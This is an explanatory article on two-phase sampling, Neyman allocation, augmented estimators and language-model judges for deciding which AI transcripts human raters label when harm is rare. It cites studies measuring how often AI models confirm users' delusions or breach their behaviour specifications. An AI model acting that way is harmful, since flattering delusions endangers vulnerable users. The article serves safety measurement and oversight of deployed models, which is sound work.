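# Choosing which AI transcripts humans label when harm is rare: two-phase sampling and safety classifiers

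## The labelling problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Companies that offer AI models to the public keep transcripts, which are records of what people type and what the models produce. A transcript can be a whole exchange or a single output. Most are harmless, but a few contain encouragement of self-harm, a threat against a religious group or a confident endorsement of somebody's delusion. To find those few automatically, developers train safety classifiers, which are models that estimate whether a transcript contains a defined harm.

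A safety classifier learns from examples that people have read and labelled as harmful or harmless. Labelling takes trained readers, time and money, so a company with millions of transcripts may be able to label only a few thousand and must choose which ones. The default is simple random sampling, which gives every transcript the same chance of selection, so the sample resembles the whole set. When harm is rare, such a sample contains almost no harmful transcripts. The main alternative is to run a cheap automatic check on every transcript and send a larger share of the suspicious ones to human raters. Survey statisticians and epidemiologists call this two-phase sampling.

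### How rare the harms are

The prevalence of a harm is the fraction of all transcripts that contain it. In 2022, OpenAI published two early prevalence figures from its work on a filter for undesired content. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. At those rates, 2,000 randomly chosen prompts would contain on average 0.8 cases of self-harm and 0.34 hateful threats. Collecting 100 examples of self-harm this way would take about 250,000 labels.

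The traffic has changed a great deal since then, but newer figures are in a similar range. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports signs of suicidal thinking in 0.05% of messages and possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01%. These figures count what users write, and harmful replies to such messages must be rarer still. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and put the rate of severe "reality distortion potential", such as a model confirming a delusional belief, at 0.076%. All of these numbers are uncertain. OpenAI warns that with events this uncommon, small differences in measurement can change the reported rate a lot.

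Some failures are much rarer. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tracked 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour in OpenAI's models and found rates that spanned four orders of magnitude. They note that a sample of 100,000 random conversations gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one event whose true rate is 0.003%. More generally, if a harm has prevalence p, the chance that n random transcripts contain none of it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. For self-harm at the 2022 rate, people would have to label about 7,500 random transcripts for a 95% chance of finding even one example, and one example is too few to train a useful classifier. Sheahan and Carroll could work with 100,000 conversations because an AI model did the grading.

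### Surrogates, flags and strata

A surrogate is an imperfect indicator of harm that is easy to obtain for every transcript, such as a keyword match, a user's complaint or a small model's score. The word comes from medical statistics. Tan and Heagerty (2019), in *Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes*, wanted to find vertebral fractures in radiology reports, which a clinician has to read to be certain. Their surrogate was the billing codes for fractures, which missed many cases but were already in the patients' records and easy to look up. A flag is a surrogate reduced to yes or no, such as "at least one fracture code" or "score above 0.8".

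Surrogates vary widely in how informative they are. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) at OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood got worse were roughly twice as likely to contain a breach of the company's Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave. That is a weak signal for choosing what to label. A precise surrogate can also select an unrepresentative sample. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) note that if you search for news about contraception using the keyword "birth control", the articles you find lean heavily towards Catholic perspectives.

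In phase one of a two-phase design, the team records the surrogate for every transcript. In phase two, the team uses the surrogate to choose a subset for raters to label. *Two-phase validation sampling via principal components to improve efficiency in multi-model estimation* (2025) describes the same arrangement for patient databases, with inexpensive information on all patients and more accurate measurements on some. Transcripts with the same surrogate value form a stratum, so a yes-or-no flag creates two strata.

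Each transcript also has a selection probability, its chance of reaching a rater. The probability is the same for every transcript within a stratum and may differ between strata. The team knows the probability because it sets it. Much of the later statistics depends on that knowledge and on the probability being above zero. Sharma and colleagues first ran a small, cheap model over their conversations, and it kept almost 90% of those with moderate or severe problems. Only the conversations it kept went on to a larger model for full classification. This is a sensible way to save money, but the conversations that the first model dropped had no chance of full classification, and reweighting the others cannot correct for their absence.

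### A million transcripts and 2,000 labels

Suppose a company holds 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 0.1% are harmful, and can pay for 2,000 human labels. It also has a flag that catches 60% of the harmful transcripts (its sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall) and leaves 99% of the harmless ones unflagged (its specificity). The numbers are invented, though the 0.1% prevalence is close to the rate Sharma and colleagues measured for severe reality distortion.

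| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 9,990 | 10,590 |
| Unflagged | 400 | 989,010 | 989,410 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The flag's precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are harmful, is 600 out of 10,590, or 5.7%. It is this low because harmless transcripts outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a 1% error rate among them produces 9,990 false alarms. OpenAI makes the same point with a medical example, noting that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, a highly accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones. Among the unflagged transcripts, 400 out of 989,410 are harmful, or 0.04%, so a flagged transcript is about 140 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one.

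If the company labels 2,000 transcripts at random, it should expect 2 harmful ones and has a 13.5% chance of getting none. If it labels 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged transcripts instead, it should expect about 57 harmful ones from the flagged stratum and 0.4 from the unflagged. A random sample would need about 57,000 labels to match that. Enrichment means raising the share of harmful transcripts in the labelled set above their prevalence, in this case about 28-fold.

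The gain is this large partly because the harm is so rare. Tan and Heagerty give an example with a less rare outcome, where prevalence is 10%, the flag has 40% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 500 labels are split evenly between the strata. The expected yield is 134 cases, compared with 50 from random sampling. At 10% prevalence, even a perfect flag could not find more than ten times as many cases as random sampling.

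The yield also depends heavily on specificity. If the flag in the million-transcript example had a specificity of 98%, false alarms would double and the same 2,000 labels would produce about 30 harmful transcripts. Halving the sensitivity to 30% would reduce the yield to about the same number. When harm is rare, losing one percentage point of specificity can therefore reduce the number of harmful transcripts in a labelled set as much as losing thirty points of sensitivity.

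The flag already catches nearly all of the 57 harms. The 400 harms it misses make up two fifths of all the harm in the traffic, but they add an average of less than 0.5 examples to the sample, and about two samples in three include none of them.

### What the labels are for

A labelled set can be used to train a classifier, estimate prevalence, or measure what a classifier misses. Tan and Heagerty note that it is often convenient to collect one set and split it between training and testing, but the selection of transcripts that is best for one purpose can be poor for another.

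The classifier needs harmful examples to train on. The crudest way to get them is to use all 2,000 labels on flagged transcripts, which would yield about 113, but none of these would be examples of harm that the flag missed. Silcock and Löwe treat a good overall classifier and full coverage of the target class as separate goals, because the usual summary scores mostly reflect the largest parts of the class, so a classifier can score well while systematically missing a smaller part.

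Estimating prevalence requires a labelled set that represents all traffic. Without adjustment, the even split does not. Of its 2,000 transcripts, 57 (2.9%) are harmful, while the prevalence is 0.1% and the precision of the flag is 5.7%. *RealCompanion* (2026), a dataset of real conversations for testing AI models' use of memory, therefore keeps a proportional sample separate from an enriched one, and only the proportional sample provides rates that describe the traffic.

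The other remedy is inverse-probability weighting, which weights each labelled transcript by one divided by its selection probability. In the example, a flagged transcript had a 1,000 in 10,590 chance of being selected, so it counts as about 10.6 transcripts, while an unflagged one counts as about 989. On average, the weighted count of harmful transcripts is then 600 flagged plus 400 unflagged, which is the correct total. The count from a single sample will vary around that average, and the even split does not necessarily minimize this variance.

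Measuring what a classifier misses is the hardest of these jobs because it requires many confirmed harmful transcripts, including some that no automatic check flagged. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, worked out how many transcripts each kind of question would need. Their transcripts came from tests of AI agents, and the "harm" was a flaw in the test, such as an answer left in the files.

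If graders catch 80% of flaws, finding none in about 75 human-graded transcripts would be enough to rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more. About 200 transcripts would be enough to estimate the rate to within five percentage points, provided it was below 10%. The target for estimating the automated scanners' sensitivity was about 100 confirmed flaws, which at a prevalence of 10% would mean reading around 1,000 transcripts. Even with oversampling of flagged transcripts, 100 was hard to reach. At the example's prevalence of 0.1%, finding that many by reading transcripts at random would mean reading about 100,000.

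Simulations by Tan and Heagerty show that a sample can be better for training a classifier but worse for testing it. Taking three flagged records for each unflagged one, instead of equal numbers, slightly improved the trained classifier but made the estimate of its accuracy noticeably less precise. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) describes a related problem with wildlife recordings. When a team labels the cases with the least certain model predictions, the labelled sample overrepresents hard cases, and the model looks worse on it than it would on ordinary data.

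### Human labels as the reference standard

All these quantities are measured against a standard of truth, usually the judgement of human raters. A sensitivity of 60% then means that the flag catches 60% of the transcripts that raters would call harmful. Human judgement remains the standard even where AI does most of the reading. At Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use a language model to label the daily sample and check its labels against those of human experts.

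Raters disagree, sometimes badly. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when ratings differ mainly because the responses differ, and near 0 when they differ mainly because of the raters and chance. The values ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, with the most disagreement on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each psychiatrist coherently explained a different clinical philosophy, so averaging over more raters would not obviously help.

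Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found much higher agreement. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect. About 75% of the ratings were unanimous and about 25% split two to one. The two studies' agreement statistics are not directly comparable, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain. Bentley and colleagues used a form with 30 specific items and trained the raters beforehand, which probably explains a good part of the gap. The raters also all worked for one company, and colleagues who train together may share blind spots.

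Raw agreement between raters is a poor measure of label quality when harm is rare. In the example, a rater who marked every transcript harmless without reading it would agree with a perfect rater 99.9% of the time. Markov and colleagues stopped relying on plain agreement in their audits for this reason. Labels can also depend on what raters see. The graders who checked the final scanners for Mohl and colleagues saw the scanners' output, which may help a tired reader find a flaw in a long transcript but also makes the human label less independent of the scanner's flag.

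Small error rates do the most damage when nearly all transcripts are harmless. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller who wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items as violations will produce about as many false positives as true ones. Weighting also magnifies single mistakes. If a rater in the example wrongly marks one of the 1,000 unflagged transcripts as harmful, that label counts as 989 transcripts, and the estimated number of harmful transcripts roughly doubles.

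## Sampling theory: choosing which cases to check when estimating a quantity

In the million-transcript example, splitting 2,000 labels evenly between flagged and unflagged transcripts yields about 57 harmful examples, where random sampling yields two. But the split improves the estimate of prevalence only slightly, for a reason that survey statisticians worked out about a century ago.

### Neyman's case for unequal sampling

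In the 1920s, statisticians disagreed about how to make a sample resemble a population. Some drew units at random, while others used "purposive selection", choosing large groups whose averages matched known national figures. Fienberg and Tanur (1996), in *Reconsidering the Fundamental Contributions of Fisher and Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, recount how the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani tried purposive selection on the 1921 census. They kept the records of 29 of Italy's 214 districts, which matched the country on seven characteristics, but then found the sample differed substantially from the country on others.

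Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, argued for random sampling within strata. The statistician divides the population into groups, draws units at random from each, scales each result up to its group's size and adds them together. The estimate is correct on average for any grouping, provided every group is sampled. The sampling rates can differ between groups, and Neyman derived the rates that give the most precise estimate. The Russian statistician Tschuprow had published the same formula for these rates in 1923, as Neyman acknowledged in 1952.

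Neyman applied his method to a survey of Polish workers. Workers might make up 60% of the people in one stratum and 5% in another. Neyman advised against skipping the second stratum, because it may be so large that it contains as many workers as the first, and their family conditions may be very different. The same problem arises with unflagged transcripts, which hold two fifths of the harm in the example, and that harm may be of a different kind.

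This method requires knowing the size of each stratum in advance. Neyman's theory of double sampling, published in 1938, removed that requirement. *Paradigms in Statistical Inference for Finite Populations* describes it as his last contribution to survey sampling. Double sampling is two-phase sampling in which the first phase covers a large sample rather than the whole population. The statistician uses that sample to estimate the stratum sizes. A company that runs a flag over its whole archive doesn't need to estimate them, because it knows them exactly.

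### The prevalence estimate and its variance

Let Wₖ be the share of all transcripts that fall in stratum k, pₖ the true harm rate there, and nₖ the number of labels spent there. If p̂ₖ is the harm rate among the labelled transcripts in the stratum, the estimated prevalence is

P̂ = Σ Wₖ p̂ₖ

Inverse-probability weighting gives the same number, because each labelled transcript in a stratum of Nₖ transcripts counts as Nₖ/nₖ. When the labelled transcripts are a small fraction of each stratum, the variance of the estimate is approximately

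Var(P̂) ≈ Σ Wₖ² Sₖ² / nₖ, where Sₖ² = pₖ(1 − pₖ)

Sₖ is the standard deviation of the yes-or-no labels in stratum k. One more label in stratum k reduces the variance of the estimate by about Wₖ²Sₖ²/nₖ². If this reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a label to the stratum with the larger reduction improves the estimate. The best allocation, called Neyman allocation, makes the reductions equal by setting nₖ proportional to WₖSₖ.

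In the example, the spread is 0.231 among flagged transcripts and 0.020 among unflagged ones. The unflagged spread is about 11 times smaller, but the unflagged stratum is 93 times larger, so it should get most of the labels, and Neyman allocation gives only 11% to flagged transcripts. The table compares several ways of allocating the 2,000 labels. The relative standard error is the typical sampling error as a percentage of the true prevalence.

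| Design | Flagged labels | Unflagged labels | Expected harmful examples | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | about 21 | about 1,979 | 2 | 71% |
| Stratified, equal rates | 21 | 1,979 | 2 | 70% |
| Neyman allocation | 219 | 1,781 | 13 | 50% |
| Even split | 1,000 | 1,000 | 57 | 63% |
| 60% to flagged | 1,200 | 800 | 68 | 71% |

The even split produces 28 times as many harmful examples as random sampling, but its estimate of prevalence is only as precise as one from about 2,500 random labels. More than 98% of the estimate's variance comes from the unflagged stratum, where the split halves the number of labels. Neyman allocation gives a more precise estimate, equivalent to one from about 4,000 random labels, but yields only 13 harmful transcripts. If more than 60% of the labels go to flagged transcripts, the estimate is less precise than if the team had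 ignored the flag.

Even the best of these estimates is imprecise. To reduce the relative standard error to 10%, the company would need to label about 91,000 randomly chosen transcripts, or about 46,000 with Neyman allocation.

The standard error is also a misleading guide to how the estimate behaves. The true number of harmful transcripts is 1,000. Two out of three even-split samples contain no harmful unflagged transcripts, and these give an estimate near 600. In most of the others, raters find one, and the estimate is about 1,600.

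A team that finds no unflagged harm may not notice the problem. The observed spread in that stratum is then zero, so the usual formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 450 to 750, which excludes the true value. Finding no harm in 1,000 sampled transcripts is compatible with up to about 3,000 harmful transcripts in the unflagged stratum.

### Selecting on the outcome and selecting on a surrogate

Much of the later theory comes from epidemiology, where the expensive measurement is often the exposure rather than the outcome. In a case-control study, the researcher already knows who is ill and has to find out what each person was exposed to. This design is called outcome-dependent sampling because a person's chance of selection depends on whether they are ill. Breslow traces it back at least to 1843, when Guy compared the occupations of men with pulmonary consumption to those of men with other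 diseases.

A case-control study works less well when the exposure is also rare, since few of the selected people will have been exposed. White (1982) proposed a two-stage design for studies where both the exposure and the disease are rare. The researcher records both for everyone in the first stage, then collects more detailed information on a subsample. Cain and Breslow (1988) explain why choosing that subsample by disease status alone is wasteful. The estimates are unbiased, but the analysis ignores what the first stage recorded about everyone else, and the subsample may contain very few exposed people. Oversampling exposed cases can make the study more powerful. White dealt with a single yes-or-no exposure, and Cain and Breslow extended the method to logistic regression, which can handle more general exposures.

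An easily measured proxy for exposure can greatly improve such a study's chance of detecting an effect. *Flexible Two-Phase studies for rare exposures* (Wild, Andrieu and colleagues, 2008) describes a planned study of bladder cancer and metalworking fluids, with 105 cases and 200 controls. Only 7% of controls in the population had been exposed to the fluids. Investigators would first ask people whether they had ever worked in the metal industry, then select mostly those who had. This raised the expected number of exposed controls from 14 to 41. If exposure doubled the odds of cancer, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, compared with 41% for an ordinary case-control study of the same size.

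This gain is much larger than in the prevalence example because the researchers were estimating an odds ratio. Its precision depends mainly on how many sampled people have the rarest combination of disease and exposure, and the proxy finds more of them. The precision of a prevalence estimate depends mainly on the large unflagged stratum.

With transcripts, the outcome is the expensive measurement. *Efficient estimation of weighted treatment effects under two-phase sampling* (Harada and Taguri, 2025) reserves the term "outcome-dependent" for designs in which phase one records the outcome for everyone. A safety team cannot do this, because nobody knows which transcripts are harmful until raters have read them, so it can only select on a surrogate for the outcome. *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification* (Lotspeich, Amorim and colleagues,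 2023) marks this difference by adding an asterisk to "case-control" when researchers choose cases from error-prone records.

Selecting transcripts by the flag produces a different sample from selecting them by their true label. If the team could draw 57 transcripts at random from all the harmful ones, the flag would have missed about 23 of them. If the team instead uses the flag to find 57 harmful transcripts, the sample will include, on average, fewer than one that the flag missed. Weighting can still give an unbiased estimate of prevalence, because selection within each stratum does not depend on the true label.

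### Adding predictions to the estimate

A surrogate can also predict the labels that nobody collected. Let f(xᵢ) be the predicted probability that transcript i is harmful, πᵢ its selection probability and yᵢ its true label (1 if harmful, 0 if not). Rᵢ is 1 if a rater labelled the transcript and 0 otherwise. For N transcripts, the augmented estimator is

P̂ = (1/N) Σ [ f(xᵢ) + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) ]

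The first term averages the predictions over all transcripts. The second corrects that average using the weighted prediction errors on the labelled transcripts. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it remains valid in large samples if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are correct. In a two-phase design, the team sets the selection probabilities, so poor predictions can make the estimate less precise but cannot bias it.

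Alonzo and Pepe (2003), in *Estimating Disease Prevalence in Two-Phase Studies*, compared estimators of this general kind with pure imputation, which fills in the missing labels from a model, and with other reweighting methods. They preferred the "semiparametric efficient" estimator, which combines predictions and weights. It was about as precise as the alternatives and more robust.

If raters label a random sample and predictions are available for a much larger set of transcripts, using the predictions reduces the number of labels needed for a given standard error by a fraction ρ², the squared correlation between prediction and label. For a yes-or-no flag and a rare harm, ρ² is roughly the flag's sensitivity times its precision. In the example, that is 0.6 × 0.057, or about 3%, so using the predictions would save about 66 of the 2,000 labels.

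With a specificity of 99.9% instead of 99%, the flag's precision would rise to about 38% and ρ² to about 22%.

Augmenting with the flag alone also adds nothing when the team has stratified the sample by the flag, because any prediction that depends only on the flag cancels out of the formula exactly, leaving the stratified estimate. A more detailed score could still help, because it can distinguish between transcripts within a stratum.

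The predictions need to be on the right scale. If a team labelled a random sample and treated every flagged transcript as certainly harmful, the first term would be 1.06%, about ten times the true prevalence. The second term would correct this on average, but the correction would depend on how many false alarms landed in the sample, so the variance would be about ten times as high as if the team had ignored the flag.

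In *Optimal Two‐Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators With Multiple Parameters*, Yang, Shepherd and colleagues (2026) study generalized raking, a closely related method that adjusts the sampling weights until the weighted sample matches known totals for the variables measured on every record. In large samples, the best version of raking is equivalent to the best augmented estimator. They simulated 10,000 records with error-prone versions of every variable, validated 1,000 of the records and estimated regression coefficients.

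In one scenario with fairly accurate surrogate records, plain weighting on a case-control sample gave a variance of 5.58 (in thousandths) for one coefficient. Raking reduced it to 2.23 without changing the sample. Changing the sampling design instead, by recalculating the allocation over four waves, reduced it to 2.71, and doing both reduced it to 1.93. In the matching scenario with less accurate records, the variance started at 5.75, and the best combination reduced it only to 4.37. The gains from better estimation and better sampling therefore overlap, and both depend on the quality of the surrogate records. However, the rarer outcome had a prevalence of about 20%, so the size of these gains is a poor guide to what to expect for harms at 0.1%.

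### When screening repays its cost

So far, getting the flag has taken no extra work. In psychiatric surveys, though, the first phase is a screening questionnaire, and researchers have to find each person and persuade them to complete it. Shrout and Newman (1989) addressed the design of such surveys for rare disorders. Newman, Shrout and Bland (1990), in *The efficiency of two-phase designs in prevalence surveys of mental disorders*, used a mathematical model and data on 3,258 residents of Edmonton, Canada, to examine whether screening was worthwhile. They concluded that screening could make both prevalence estimation and case finding more efficient, but that in some applications the gain was too small to justify the extra complexity.

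The theory of double sampling shows why. If a survey screens n′ people and then interviews a fraction νₖ of those in stratum k, the variance of its prevalence estimate is

Var(P̂) ≈ (1/n′) [ S² + Σ Wₖ Sₖ² (1/νₖ − 1) ]

where S² is the variance of the true diagnosis over the whole population. The first term is the variance that would remain if the survey interviewed everyone it screened, and the second is the penalty for interviewing only some of them. Skipping interviews saves money but increases the penalty.

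Suppose a disorder affects 5% of people, and a questionnaire has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If an interview costs ten times as much as the questionnaire, the best two-phase design achieves a given precision for about 17% less money than interviewing a random sample. In that design, researchers interview everyone who screens positive and about a third of the rest. If an interview costs only five times as much, the saving falls to about 3%, which would hardly pay for the extra administration.

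In the transcript example, screening breaks even when flagging a transcript costs about a fifth as much as having a human label it. Automated flags usually cost far less than that, and a keyword search costs almost nothing. But having a large language model read every transcript can be expensive. At one cent per transcript, screening a million would cost $10,000, as much as 2,000 human labels at $5 each. Double sampling can reduce this cost by screening only a random part of the archive.

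### Pilot waves

To use Neyman allocation, the team must know the spread within each stratum, which depends on the harm rates it is trying to estimate. Neyman suggested a preliminary enquiry to estimate the spreads, and warned that adjusting the sampling rates wrongly could be worse than sampling every stratum at the same rate.

A separate pilot study costs money, so McIsaac and Cook, in *Adaptive sampling in two-phase designs*, proposed using the first part of phase two as the pilot. Researchers collect some of the expensive measurements, use them to estimate the unknown quantities, and then decide where to spend the rest of the budget. In simulations based on a study of arthritis, this was nearly as efficient as a design based on the true values. Recalculating after every patient also worked well but is often impractical, and two waves of measurement were nearly as good. Based on those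 results, Lotspeich and colleagues spent half of their budget on the first wave. Yang and colleagues report that two to six waves have been useful in practice.

In *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling*, Lotspeich, Kedar and colleagues (2025) studied whether a ten-part health score calculated from hospital records could predict hospital and emergency visits. They had records for 1,000 patients but could check only 100 charts by hand, which took four reviewers six months. After some preliminary checks, they ran simulations to choose a sampling strategy for the rest of the 100. The best strategy selected patients whose hospital use was most surprising given their recorded health and age.

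The reviewers found that 99% of the values they checked were correct. The main benefit of the review was filling gaps, which raised the average number of available score components from six to seven. Picking only the most surprising patients suited this study because its statistical model used all 1,000 records, but inverse-probability weighting would rule out this approach because it requires every patient to have some chance of selection.

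Pilots are riskier when the outcome is very rare. Suppose the company in the example uses its first 1,000 labels as a pilot, split evenly between flagged and unflagged transcripts. There is an 82% chance that none of the 500 unflagged transcripts is harmful. In that case the observed spread among them is zero, and if the company uses that figure, Neyman allocation assigns all the remaining labels to flagged transcripts. The final sample has 1,500 flagged and 500 unflagged transcripts, and its relative standard error is 89%, worse than random sampling.

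Simple adjustments can prevent this. McIsaac and Cook added two artificial observations to each stratum before estimating the unknown quantities, and Lotspeich and colleagues set a minimum sample size for every stratum. If the company adds one imaginary harmful and one imaginary harmless transcript to each stratum, its estimate of the unflagged spread will be too high rather than zero. It will then use the second 1,000 labels on unflagged transcripts, and the relative standard error will be about 52%, close to the best possible 50%. An allocation can work well without being very accurate, as long as it gives the large stratum enough labels.

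### Language-model judges

The surrogate is now often a language-model judge, a model that grades AI outputs. Teams commonly check that the judge agrees with human raters on a small set of examples, then use its ratings alone. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes keeping the human ratings in the analysis. The judge rates every output, people rate a random subset, and the augmented estimator combines both sets of ratings.

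Kim also provides a formula for how many human ratings this takes. Let n* be the number that would be enough without a judge, N the number of outputs the judge rates, and π the fraction that people also rate. The combined design is as precise as n* human ratings when

N/n* = 1 + (1 − ρ²)(1 − π)/π

Suppose a study would need 200 human ratings without a judge, and the judge's ratings explain 70% of the variance in human ratings (ρ² = 0.7). If the judge rates 2,000 outputs, 65 human ratings are enough. More judge ratings can reduce this number to no lower than 200 × (1 − ρ²) = 60.

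A weak judge saves few human ratings, however many outputs it rates. With n* = 100 and ρ² = 0.1, doubling the judge's ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings needed from 95 to 92. With ρ² = 0.8, the same doubling reduces them from 33 to 25. For the flag in the transcript example, where ρ² is about 3%, replacing 2,000 random labels would still take at least about 1,934 human labels. Using the formula also requires estimating ρ² from a pilot, and if that estimate is too high, the team will collect too few human ratings.

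Kim then asks how much a team can save by sending more human ratings to the types of output where the judge is less reliable. The largest saving, compared with rating every type at the same rate, was 12.9%, when ρ² was 0.8 for one type of output and 0.1 for the other. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the saving was just over 2%.

These savings are smaller than in the transcript example, where Neyman allocation halves the number of labels needed, because Kim's calculation assumes that human ratings vary equally in both strata and only the judge's reliability differs. When a flag separates transcripts by how likely they are to be harmful, the labels vary far more in one stratum than in the other. Stratification can therefore save more than 12.9%.

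Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, replace fixed strata with a method that gives each item its own probability of being labelled, based on how uncertain a model is about it. An earlier approach made this probability proportional to the uncertainty. OPAL instead learns a smooth curve relating the two that minimizes the estimated variance within the labelling budget. An initial batch of labels, much like a pilot wave, can be used to estimate the unknown quantities this requires. OPAL also tunes how heavily the final estimate relies on the model's predictions, which helps when those predictions are poor.

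OPAL was tested on chest X-rays, to estimate how the odds of an enlarged heart differed between patients above and below the age of 40. With 10% to 20% of the images labeled, its estimates were about as precise as those from labeling nearly three times as many images chosen at random. But few companies could have people label 10% of a million transcripts.

When harm is rare, it matters a great deal how the measure of uncertainty varies with the predicted probability p. For p below one half, the earlier approach uses 2p. In the transcript example, this makes a flagged transcript 140 times as likely to be labelled as an unflagged one, and 60% of the labels go to the flagged stratum. The resulting estimate is no more precise than one from simple random sampling. Neyman allocation uses the standard deviation, which is close to the square root of p when p is small, so a flagged transcript is only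 about 11 times as likely to be labelled.

A better surrogate improves the estimate more than any of these refinements. Suppose a judge caught 90% of the harmful transcripts and half of the transcripts it flagged were harmful, which at 0.1% prevalence requires a specificity of about 99.9%. Combining its verdicts with a random sample of labels would reduce the number of labels needed by about 45%. Stratifying by verdict, with Neyman allocation, would reduce the relative standard error to about 24% with 2,000 labels.

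## Theory: what a flag-enriched sample does to a trained classifier

Neyman allocation, which suits estimates of prevalence, assigns 89% of the labels in the transcript example to unflagged transcripts. A team that wants to train a classifier has good reason to label mostly flagged transcripts instead. The classifier has to learn how harmful transcripts differ from harmless ones, and it won't learn much from the 13 harmful examples that Neyman allocation yields. Labelling more flagged transcripts supplies more harmful examples but also changes the mix of transcripts the classifier learns from. Whether that change makes the classifier worse depends on the flag, the model and the training method.

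### Surrogate-guided sampling

Tan and Heagerty call a two-phase design surrogate-guided sampling when selection depends only on a yes-or-no flag and usually favours flagged records. The classifier still trains on the raters' labels and never uses the flag in their place.

Let R be the share of the labelled sample that is flagged, q₁ the harm rate among flagged transcripts (the flag's precision) and q₀ the harm rate among unflagged ones. To make a share t of the sample harmful, the team needs

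R = (t − q₀) / (q₁ − q₀)

In the example, q₁ is 5.7% and q₀ is 0.04%, so a sample that is 5% harmful has to be 88% flagged. No choice of R gives a balanced sample, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless transcripts, because even an all-flagged sample is only 5.7% harmful. Tan and Heagerty's illustrative flag, with 40% sensitivity and 95% specificity, can produce a balanced sample when prevalence is 20%, if 69% of the sample is flagged, but not when prevalence is 11% or less. The transcript flag's specificity would have to rise from 99% to about 99.94% to make a balanced sample possible.

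Tan and Heagerty measure enrichment by dividing the odds of harm in the labelled sample by the odds in a random sample. The result depends on two likelihood ratios. LR+ compares how often harmful and harmless transcripts are flagged, and equals sensitivity / (1 − specificity). LR− compares how often they are unflagged, and equals (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. When harm is rare,

enrichment odds ratio ≈ R(LR+) + (1 − R)(LR−)

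The transcript flag has an LR+ of 60 and an LR− of 0.4, so the approximation gives 30 for an even split. The exact figure is 29.

Under this formula, the yield depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity. Sensitivity is the numerator of LR+, so raising it from 60% to 70% at 99% specificity raises LR+ from 60 to 70. The false-alarm rate is the denominator, so raising specificity from 99% to 99.5% at 60% sensitivity doubles LR+ from 60 to 120. LR− hardly matters, since it is below 1 for any useful flag.

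*Sampling designs for resource efficient collection of outcome labels for machine-learning* (Tan, 2018) compares two flags with almost the same AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, counting ties as half. For a yes-or-no flag, AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The first flag has 40% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the second has 67% and 66%. At 10% prevalence, drawing half the sample from records the first flag marks and half from the rest multiplies the odds that a sampled record is a case by 3.3. Tan lists 1.75 for the second flag, but the dissertation's exact formula gives about 1.2.

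Tan suggests a specificity of 95% or more is ideal. That advice suits medical outcomes with a prevalence of 5% or 10% but is much too lenient for rare harms. If the transcript flag had 95% specificity, the even split would yield about 12 harmful transcripts instead of 57.

Making a flag stricter can also narrow the kinds of cases it finds. Tan and Heagerty could have required two fracture codes in a patient's record instead of one, but they warn that this might have selected mostly chronic rather than acute fractures. They suggest sampling separately from records with no codes, one code, and two or more.

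### Where the approximation fails

The approximation is poor for Tan and Heagerty's own data. Their fracture flag had 27% sensitivity, 99% specificity and a reported LR+ of 26. For an even split, the formula gives a ratio of about 13, but they estimated the actual ratio at 7.1 (95% interval 5.7 to 9.0).

This happens because the formula requires cases to be rare among flagged records as well as overall. The exact ratio is a weighted average of the same two likelihood ratios, with weights proportional to R(1 − q₁) and (1 − R)(1 − q₀) instead of R and 1 − R. In the transcript example, 94% of flagged transcripts are harmless, so the weights barely change. But at a prevalence of 10%, about three quarters of the flagged radiology reports would describe fractures. This greatly reduces the weight on LR+, and the exact formula gives about 6.3, which is within the reported interval. For harms at 0.1%,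 the approximation is safe unless the flag is very precise.

Tan and Heagerty also report an LR− of 1.36, which would mean that patients without a fracture code were more likely to have a fracture than the average patient. Their sensitivity and specificity give (1 − 0.27) / 0.99, or 0.74, and 1 / 0.74 is about 1.36, so they appear to have inverted the ratio. Tan's dissertation has the same problem, reporting 1.4 instead of about 0.72. The error has little effect on the enrichment figure, which depends mostly on LR+.

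### Why harmful examples limit learning

Most of the theory concerns logistic regression. This model multiplies each feature of a transcript, such as the count of a particular word, by a coefficient, then adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Training estimates the coefficients, and the classifier's quality depends on how accurate those estimates are.

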